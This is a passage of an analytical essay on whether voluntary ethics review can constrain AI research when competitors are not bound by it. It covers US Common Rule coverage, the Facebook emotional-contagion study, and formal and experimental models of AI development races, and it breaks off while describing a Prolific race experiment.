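# Whether voluntary ethics review can govern AI research when competitors are not bound by it

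## Which AI research must pass ethics review and which need not

Ethics review is the examination of a research project for possible harm, before or during the work, by people other than the researchers. Universities have long required research on people to be reviewed by an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Private companies now do a large part of AI research with their own money, and few laws require them to submit it for ethics review. Most of the constraints on their research are voluntary, such as advisory boards, codes of conduct, safety policies and public promises. A company that adopts such constraints competes with companies that may not, so its restraint might change what the field builds or might only shift the work to a competitor.

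### What a committee does and where its power comes from

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal departments and agencies. It dates from 1991, and the government revised it heavily in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes the rule as governing federally supported research on human subjects, mainly through committee review and informed consent.

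In most cases, two definitions determine whether AI research must pass ethics review. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living person from whom the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, so rearranging what someone sees on a screen can count.

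A committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It checks that the study keeps risks to subjects low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that people give informed consent. It can approve a project, demand changes or refuse. Work under a federal grant that needs the committee's approval cannot start until the institution certifies that the committee has approved it. Review is called binding when it can stop a project in this way. Some university committees have only advisory power, which lets them recommend changes but not require them. The University of Zurich's committee had only advisory power over a covert test of AI persuasion on the forum site Reddit.

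Whether research on people must go to an ethics committee depends on who funds it. Federal departments support such research only at institutions that have promised in writing to comply with the Common Rule. The United States has no comprehensive regulations for studies without federal support, according to *Lesson 1* from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rule. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research on people anyway. Until recently, they could also place their privately funded studies under federal oversight by ticking a box on the federal assurance form. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed the box for removal, and the office changed the form in March 2026. Universities may still apply the rule to all their research, according to CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, but OHRP no longer oversees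 that policy.

Much university review is voluntary on the university's part. A professor with a private grant must obey the committee because the university requires it, and unless a state law mandates review, the university has chosen to require it. This weakens the contrast between bound universities and unbound companies. Federal oversight is not especially settled either. HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025 after six months in post. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had just arranged for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised Common Rule that, in Klote's view, rested on expert opinion and lacked evidence.

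The other source of pressure is journals, many of which require everything they publish to comply with the Common Rule, regardless of who funded it. This requirement affects researchers whom the rule doesn't cover, but only if they want to publish, and journals usually apply it after the experiment is over.

### Research that a company pays for itself

These requirements mostly do not apply to a private company that runs experiments on people with its own money. The main exception is medical research. A company testing a new drug or medical device must follow the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules even if it takes no federal money. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, President Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were among those who wanted, on moral grounds, to extend the Common Rule to other privately funded research. Opponents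 prevailed, arguing that an extension would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the studies it covered would carry little risk.

An experiment on Facebook made the gap famous. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a test of whether moods spread between people who never meet face to face. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time. For one week in January 2012, the experiment altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook users see first.

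Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. One group of users then saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user viewed the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's account number. Because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, removing positive posts shrank the feed more. Each group therefore needed its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Users were not told about the experiment, though they could still see the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

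The researchers then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand (a fall of 0.1 percentage points), and their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects are tiny by the standard of Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups as a fraction of the spread within them. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and the effects here ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the effects were too small to matter, and replied that even 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's size in early 2013. That seems right, but the risk must be multiplied across the same number of users.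 An average over 689,003 people also gives very little information about the few who were already struggling that week.

The paper on the Facebook experiment relied for consent on the Data Use Policy that every user accepts on joining. *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder, 2016) notes that Facebook's terms did not mention research until four months after the experiment, and that no age filter kept minors out of the sample.

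According to a university statement reproduced in Grimmelmann's (2014) *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell's committee did not review the study because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results. The committee concluded that he was therefore not directly engaged in human research. HHS generally considers an institution "engaged" when its staff obtain data by intervening or interacting with people, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain the subjects' consent. That list does not include helping to design an experiment that somebody else carries out. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with performing it, which is ethically awkward for Cornell but perhaps not a legal problem. VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reported that Michelle Meyer, a scholar of research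 ethics, agreed that federal policy did not require a review.

Accounts of Cornell's part in the Facebook News Feed study differ. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), remembered the authors' letter as citing Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch. Cornell's first statement said that Hancock never had access to any data. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014) gives a narrower version, that he had no access to individual, identifiable data. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), by the law professor James Grimmelmann, calls the wider danger "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution outsources enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape review and consent.

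In July 2014 PNAS attached an expression of concern to the paper, a formal notice that warns readers of a problem without withdrawing the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), affirmed that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but said that Facebook had no obligation to do so and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish. Verma was still concerned that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. By October Facebook had apologised. This penalty came some two and a half years after the experiment and fell on a company that had published its results. The bioethicist Eric Meslin, in Relias Media's *Special Report*, thought that virtually every social platform was doing something similar and warned that singling out Facebook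 could drive the research underground.

Some lawyers think the law already reached further. The Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives subjects more protection. Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, both then at the University of Maryland's law school, wrote to the state's attorney general that a 2002 statute, House Bill 917, made Facebook's experiment illegal, along with one in which the dating site OkCupid misled users about their compatibility. They read the statute as applying the Common Rule to all research on people in Maryland, whoever funds it. According to MediaPost, they said it requires researchers to describe an experiment to its subjects, disclose the risks and let people opt out. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

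The best reply, in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*, is that a company testing its own product is not trying to produce generalizable knowledge, so its tests are not "research" in the rule's sense. If they were, a website would need a committee's approval for every A/B test, a routine comparison of two versions of a page shown to different users. This argument is persuasive for tests of headlines and button colours, but less so for a study that set out to answer a question in psychology and appeared in a scientific journal. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that a company that keeps its findings to itself has a better legal defence than one that shares them.

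In Europe, by contrast, Britain's Information Commissioner and the French authorities inquired into whether the experiment had broken data protection law, according to Schroeder. Such law covers the handling of personal data, so it applies to a private company regardless of who funds the work. But it differs from ethics review, because the inquiries came after the paper and concerned what Facebook had done with data, and no committee had to decide beforehand whether the experiment was worth subjecting people to.

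### Harms that committees do not weigh

Extending the Common Rule to every company would leave most AI research unreviewed, because the rule limits what review committees consider. When they weigh risks against benefits, they should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. This limit is sensible, because a university committee that could veto studies for their political implications would be dangerous. But the harms people fear from AI research come largely from later use, when somebody applies a method for cheaper persuasion or a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. A committee can properly approve such a project without considering those harms, as long as it has protected the participants.

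SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to minimise risks to living people who are exposed to a study without being its subjects. That would help bystanders to the research, but it would not obviously help the people who encounter the finished technology some years later.

Much AI research has no human subjects. A team can train a model, score it on test questions or attack its safeguards without involving anyone outside the team. Using data about people does not necessarily bring research under the rule, which excludes information that does not identify anyone and exempts research on publicly available information. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question for policymakers whether the rule should apply when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. It also notes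 the concern that AI is making supposedly anonymous data easier to trace back to individuals.

Even in AI safety and ethics, simulations and automated tests far outnumber studies with human participants, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in the field and interviewed 17. Respondents rated lack of time the worst obstacle to such studies, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Ethics compliance scored only 1. Most respondents were academics, who generally have access to an ethics committee, so review seems to be a fairly small obstacle for people in that position.

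Three of the 17 interviewees worked in companies or non-profits, and Bo and colleagues cite all three on how the lack of formal ethics review there hinders research on people. One of them, a manager at a non-profit, funds student fellowships at universities instead. Three volunteers are a very small sample, but their accounts are a reason to doubt that organisations without an ethics committee do whatever research they like. Some of their staff may avoid such research or send it to an institution that has a committee.

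### One persuasion study, in a university and in a company

In a hypothetical study, a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot changes more people's minds about a tax proposal when it has information about their age, job and money worries. Two thousand adults will each talk to it for ten minutes and give their opinion before and after. To keep them from being on guard against persuasion, the researcher plans to tell them the study is about how helpful chatbots are.

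At a university, the researcher starts with an application. The project counts as research on human subjects because it aims at general knowledge and does something to people in order to observe the result. If a federal agency funds it, the Common Rule applies directly. If not, university policy probably sends it to the same office. The researcher might hope for the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which covers brief and harmless tasks with adults who agree beforehand. But because the study gives participants a false description, it must go to review unless they also agree in advance to be misled about its purpose. One experienced committee member may be able to review it alone if it is of a listed type and the risk is minimal. That member can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full committee can refuse it. The reviewers might want the answers stored without names,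 or an explanation for participants afterwards, but they would not consider how a political campaign could use the published method.

At a company, the same idea arises as a product question. A team assigns two million existing users to two versions of the chatbot. No federal rule requires a committee to review the plan, because the company is paying for the work and no medical product is involved. A lawyer may check the plan against the terms of service. If the company has an internal review process, the plan goes through it, but the reviewers work for the same executives as the product team, and an executive can overrule them. If the team wants to publish, a journal may ask about ethics approval, but by then the experiment has run. Otherwise, there is no further review. By Cornell's reasoning, a university co-author who has seen only summary figures may not need approval either.

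The company's study has a thousand times as many participants as the university's but goes through fewer checks. The gap in subject matter appears if the researchers then replace the participants with a language model that plays the voter. They have a second model argue with it and train the second model on its successes. Neither the company nor the university now has human subjects, so neither has anything to send to a committee under the Common Rule, although the resulting model may be more persuasive than one from either of the earlier studies.

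### Who can say no

Companies have several substitutes for a university committee, which are best compared by who can use them to stop a project. An ethics board reviews particular projects, so its decisions can in principle be binding. Whether they are depends on the board's founding terms, above all whether staff must submit their projects and whether the chief executive can overrule a refusal. A code of ethics describes how members of a firm or profession should behave, and normally the researcher alone applies it to a project. A professional body may punish a breach later, if it learns of one.

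Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, also write frontier safety policies, which state what safeguards a model needs if it has certain capabilities. These policies can stop work, since a model that crosses a threshold may have to wait. But the people who judge whether it has crossed usually answer to the lab, and the lab can rewrite the policy. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required, and it may not give anyone inside the company any power. If the company breaks it, outsiders can complain, and the main sanction is bad publicity, though recent laws on frontier labs legally require some of what the labs had promised.

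These forms overlap, and a commitment can create a board with real authority. One way to tell them apart, whatever they are called, is to ask who could halt the persuasion study and who could overrule that person. At a company, somebody can nearly always overrule a decision to halt the study. At a university with a federal grant, nobody on campus can, because covered work may not start without the committee's approval.

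### How competition can defeat a voluntary no

Even if a company's reviewers refuse the persuasion study and the refusal holds, competition can still undo its effect in three ways. People often confuse these, although they leave different evidence.

Substitution means that another group does the work that the first one declined. For example, a rival runs the persuasion study that a company refused to run, and the knowledge exists after all. Detecting substitution requires following a particular project that someone declined on a known date and finding the same work done later elsewhere. A rival that was already halfway through would have finished whatever the first company did, but if the rival needs three more years, the refusal has delayed the work by that long, which may be worthwhile.

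Selection acts on groups and does not depend on any particular project. Groups that accept review lose money, staff or influence to those that do not. For example, a rival that skips review wins customers with a more persuasive chatbot and uses the revenue to hire more researchers. After a while, most of the field's work happens in groups without review, even if every company keeps its own standards. Testing for this would mean comparing how reviewed and unreviewed groups fare over time in funding, hiring and market share, which is difficult because they differ in many other respects. If review is as small a burden as the survey by Bo and colleagues suggests, selection through delay and paperwork should be weak. Selection through the projects that a company gives up could be much stronger, but the survey did not measure that. Substitution and selection are both called displacement, since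 in both cases unconstrained work takes the place of constrained work.

Erosion occurs when an organisation that has ethics review weakens or drops its own rules under pressure from rivals. For example, a company might keep its review board but stop sending it product experiments, or let a manager approve what a committee used to decide. The evidence consists of earlier and later versions of a policy, changes in the board's powers, and the number of projects the board stopped each year. A weaker rule does not prove erosion by itself, because organisations also drop rules that turned out to be useless. The case is stronger if the change comes soon after a competitor's move, and stronger still if the company gives the competitor as its reason.

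In what Grimmelmann calls IRB laundering, researchers place their work from the start where no ethics committee will see it. This resembles substitution, but it involves no rival and no refusal, so a count of declined projects would not include it.

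## What mathematical models predict when only some competitors hold back

Suppose two labs start with the same output. One doubles its output every year. The other puts its projects through ethics review, and the delays limit its growth to 1.8-fold a year. After five years, the first lab produces 32 times its original output and the reviewed lab about 19 times, so the reviewed lab accounts for about 37% of their combined output. After ten years, its share is about 26%. Both labs are still growing and neither has changed its rules, so the reviewed lab loses share through selection alone, without any erosion of its standards.

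Only the ratio between the two labs' growth rates matters here. The reviewed lab loses a tenth of its relative size each year, so it would keep pace if review also brought benefits worth about 11% extra a year. Customers might trust it more, or good researchers might prefer to work there. If such benefits closed half the gap, the lab would grow 1.9-fold a year and have 44% of the output after five years. The benefits would have to recur every year, because a single 20% jump at the start, perhaps from good publicity, would keep the reviewed lab ahead for less than two years.

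The effect of review also depends on whether the delays accumulate. If review sets a lab back by two months once, and the lab then doubles every year like its rival, its share stays at 47%. Review of a single project looks more like this, since the committee delays only the start. But if each project builds on the last, the delays accumulate and the lab grows more slowly than its rival. All these numbers are invented, and it isn't obvious that trust would favour the careful lab. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists a better reputation among the advantages of finishing first.

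The arithmetic also assumes that each lab's growth is fixed. In formal models of AI races, labs respond to one another, and their responses can make one lab's restraint more or less valuable than the arithmetic implies.

### Teams that cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

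Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway and has only added to its own risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Once there are enough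 teams that each benefits from choosing less than complete safety, doubling their number halves the safety level.

The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and more knowledge generally does too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. In the two-team case, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. When everybody's capability is public, the leader can keep a safety level as high as its lead over the runner-up. At any higher level, the runner-up could gain by undercutting it, so closer races are more dangerous.

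Adding teams generally increases the risk, but it reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters enough. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

In this model, competition leads every team to lower its own standards. As Askell and colleagues describe the mechanism, a company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending.

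Voluntary ethics review, however, is closer to a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out, in which one team restricts itself and the others don't. The same equations cover it. Suppose there are two teams, μ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows any capabilities. If both choose freely, each picks a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team instead binds itself to complete safety and its rival knows this, the rival's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it can take more care and still beat a team slowed by its commitment. The bound team wins a third of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to about 12%.

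Surprisingly, the bound team's own expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. But it would do better still by promising complete safety and secretly working at a safety level of about 0.7, and a rival that suspected this would go back to cutting corners. So the benefit depends on the promise being hard to break. An ethics board with the power to stop a project might make it hard to break, though that seems less likely if the chief executive can overrule the board.

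### Pledges, and punishment for breaking them

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds, in which players tend to copy whoever has been doing well. Careful players give up some of their payoff in every round and advance at speed 1. Reckless players give up nothing and advance at a higher speed, s. Han and colleagues include getting ethical approval among the things that slow careful players down. A player that is reckless throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

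When the race is short and the final prize is far larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds. If everyone is reckless, the prize arrives s times as fast but is lost with probability p, so the racers as a group are better off careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But if they copy whoever is successful, they become careful only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). This second threshold is much higher because a reckless racer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize.

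For a reckless speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is below 0.33, recklessness benefits both the individual team and the group. Between the thresholds, all teams end up reckless even though they would all gain if everyone were careful. Above 0.78, teams become careful without outside pressure. With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top range disappears, since a larger group is more likely to contain a reckless team. In long races, where the prize is so remote that steady income matters more, careful teams do well without outside pressure unless both the risk and the chance of detection are small.

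The short race is a questionable guide to ethics review because a lab with even a tiny lead wins the entire prize. As a result, if skipping review makes a lab only 5% faster, the upper threshold falls only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.68. Some markets may reward only the leader, but most companies that launch a product two weeks after a competitor don't lose everything.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the short race. Before two players race, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. The other player or an outside institution can penalize anyone who pledges and then plays recklessly. A player who never pledged faces no penalty for recklessness.

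This exemption exists because punishing all risk-taking can do harm. In the low-risk zone, the racers gain from speed. If punishment is effective and puts little burden on the punisher, punishing every reckless act makes them careful when they would all be better off taking the risk. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and for a new technology it usually doesn't. Pledges avoid this problem. At low risk, openly reckless players who never pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, players who pledge, keep their word and punish partners who cheat dominate. At high risk, players are careful without a pledge.

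Two details limit how far this result applies to AI companies. First, the penalty is severe. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful player. Bad publicity, the main sanction for a broken AI promise, is probably much milder. Second, some cheats survive if punishing also sets the punisher back a lot.

In the main version of the model, players who pledge to be careful still play recklessly if their partner refuses to commit. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a variant where these players stay careful regardless, but the main version offers little reassurance to a lab that wants to keep its review process while a rival refuses to have one.

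### A disaster that would end both firms' profits

Fear of catastrophe can restrain competitors even without punishment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down on their own.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face the same probability per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. This probability can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises.

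The most important comparison is between racing, where both firms advance at full speed forever, and pacing, where they advance together exactly as fast as the safety threshold rises. This example uses a discount rate of 0.3 a year, profits that start at 1 a year and grow by 0.2 a year when both firms race, and a safety threshold that rises at speed 0.5.

Pacing firms move at half speed, so their profits grow by 0.1 a year, and they face no hazard. Those profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), which is 5. Racing firms' profits grow by 0.2, but the chance of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does. If the hazard is constant, racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard), or 1/(0.1 + hazard). With no hazard, racing is worth 10, twice the value of pacing. At a hazard of 0.05 it is worth 6.7, at 0.1 it is worth 5, the same as pacing, and at 0.2 it is worth 3.3.

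This tells the firms which future they would rather share. It doesn't tell them whether they will get it, because each firm controls only its own speed. For an equilibrium, neither firm must be able to gain by changing course alone, whatever has happened up to then. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- Below a hazard of 0.1, pacing cannot last. A firm that races will earn at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and here that is worth more than pacing.
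- Above 0.1, pacing is an equilibrium, but for a while racing is one as well.
- Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a second cutoff, which equals one minus the speed of safety, times the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its own profit.

The joint growth rate of 0.2 in the example could combine a gain of 0.4 a year in profit growth from a firm's own progress with a loss of 0.2 from its rival's. The second cutoff would then be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and racing 4, but two firms that expect each other to race will still race. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, so if the firms are level and only one stops, the other keeps approaching the danger at the same speed, and the firm that stopped has given up profit without making anyone safer.

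Fudenberg and Koh work through a similar case in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. Against a rival that never slows, the firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore reject the plan, but one with even a modest concern for other people might not.

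The middle region is the most encouraging part of the model for voluntary restraint, because the firms' expectations of each other decide the outcome. A believable announcement could move them from racing to pacing without changing anyone's interests. Expectations can also matter when one competitor is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, includes a case where both would pause if they trusted each other, and another where the frontrunner prefers to pause even though the laggard would still rather race.

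Restraint gets harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between when a firm develops capabilities and when those capabilities become visible and start to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks away can then build a lead before its rival can react. In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, pacing is possible under their formula as long as the delay is below about 3.1 years. With a hazard of 0.11, barely above the first cutoff, a delay of just over six months rules it out. Above the second cutoff, pacing survives any delay.

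This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so each can speed up if a rival does, and the prospect of that response discourages them all from speeding up first. Their model is more realistic for AI companies, which repeatedly make decisions about speed and safety. It also gives companies a selfish reason to let outside evaluators see unreleased models.

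### One restrained lab among three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one restrained lab would achieve, which neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh try to do. The estimate covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, so a lab that speeds up endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but has no reason to take its rivals' losses into account.

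Without a common rule, the three labs put 50% of their computing power into this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A single rule that served their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce their share of computing power from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the benefit of a rule for all three.

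Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs choose 50%. The levels in the results therefore reflect these choices rather than findings. The model contributes the comparison between one lab holding back and all of them doing so. In a version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still helps, but the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

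In the two-team version of Armstrong's model above, binding one team removed about three quarters of the risk, far more than in Gan's model. This is partly because only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong's race, while every lab in Gan's model poses a risk all the time, so most of the danger remains when two of the three labs are unrestrained. Gan's lower figure is probably the better guide, because ethics review deals with harms that any lab's projects can cause, whether or not the lab wins a race.

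Adding labs makes the problem worse in this model too. With the strength of competition held constant, two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three would devote 50%, and four would devote 95%, the most the model allows. All the labs would slow down, according to Gan, if each published its findings about capabilities immediately, because none could then get ahead, though in practice releases are late and incomplete.

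Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the labs keep racing because the accord leaves each one free to choose its speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would react to the lower danger by moving 75% of their computing power into capability research. If a common rule set their pace, the same safety effort would lower the chance to about 4%. Ethics review could have a similar side effect if it makes a line of research safe enough that companies pursue it harder.

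A delay also hurts a lab less in Gan's contest than in the one where the first to finish takes everything. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8%. If review delayed one of three otherwise equal labs by two months, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 30%. A company might well accept that reduction in return for fewer scandals.

### Harm that competitors share and harm to other people

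When firms in these models hold back without being punished, they do so because the disaster would hit them too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's teams all get 0 after a disaster, so it affects every firm equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the disaster ends both firms' profits, and in Gan's it wipes out every lab's stake. Han's reckless player loses its own winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people play a race game, also tests a risk that falls on the player who takes it.

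Ethics review mostly protects people outside the company doing the research. In the hypothetical persuasion study, the people who could be harmed are the participants and, later, voters who talk to a more persuasive chatbot, while the company's owners may never notice the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little incentive to reduce them. It gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

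In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard counts only events that end the firms' profits. If research hurts other people but leaves profits alone, the hazard is zero no matter how many people it hurts, and racing is worth 10 to a firm while pacing is worth 5. If serious harm to outsiders happened at a rate of 0.5 a year, and one such event in ten shut down the industry, the hazard would be 0.05 and racing would still be worth more, at 6.7 against 5. The firms would be indifferent if one event in five shut down the industry. These figures assume that firms ignore society's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which took some account of them would find pacing easier to sustain.

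Harm to outsiders also changes which risks are worth taking. Han and colleagues call recklessness collectively beneficial at low risk, but they count only the racers' payoffs. Suppose each setback costs outsiders as much as the reckless player loses. For a speed of 1.5, the level of risk above which everyone should be careful then drops from 0.33 to 0.17. The racers are still reckless up to a risk of 0.78, because none of the added losses fall on them, so competition produces the wrong result over a wider range of risks.

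The risk of a disaster that would harm every competitor may not restrain any of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who must each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first or let the other do it. Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 20, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 1,000 in a disaster. The player who deploys expects 80 − 20 − 200, a loss of 140. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, and so expects a loss of 200. Deploying is better by 60. If each player lost 10,000 in a disaster, both would expect to lose far more, but deploying would still be better by 60 because the added loss is the same for both.

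Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's reach different conclusions because waiting has different effects in them. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, just as dangerously, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, which reduces the danger. A lab deciding whether to hold back needs to know which situation it is in, and that depends largely on whether someone else would do the work instead. If someone would, at the same time and no more safely, Tan's reasoning applies.

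A lab that reviews its work thoroughly and distrusts everyone else may have the strongest reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, waiting means an expected loss of 300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 60 to 160. That advantage also grows with the size of the disaster.

A loss that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out. In the same example, a penalty of 300 for causing a disaster would remove the whole advantage of going first. This suggests that harm to outsiders need not be harder to control than shared harm, provided somebody can make the responsible company pay for it. Liability law does this in principle, and so does a pledge that carries a serious penalty. But Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster to stop competition from making them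 deploy earlier than is best for the two of them together, and no company could pay that for a global catastrophe.

Ethics review usually requires less of a company than these models assume. Slowing down a whole company is expensive, but changing a consent form or storing answers without names costs almost nothing. A company might make such changes out of decency or to keep its staff happy. The models become more relevant when reviewers reject something lucrative. If the persuasion study would have produced a chatbot that wins customers, a company that obeys its reviewers loses money that rivals can still make by ignoring theirs. Fear of a shared disaster gives neither the company nor its rivals a reason to stop.

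## What experiments show about competition, ethics codes and taking risks

The mathematical models of AI races assume that competitors follow their incentives. Researchers can test this assumption by paying volunteers to race each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports such an experiment with 172 pairs of players. Each pair played a short version of the race between careful and reckless developers that Han and colleagues had studied mathematically.

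### A race for two pounds

The players came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each ran an imaginary company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the end won £2, and tied players split it. Unsafe also paid 2.8 pence more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did.

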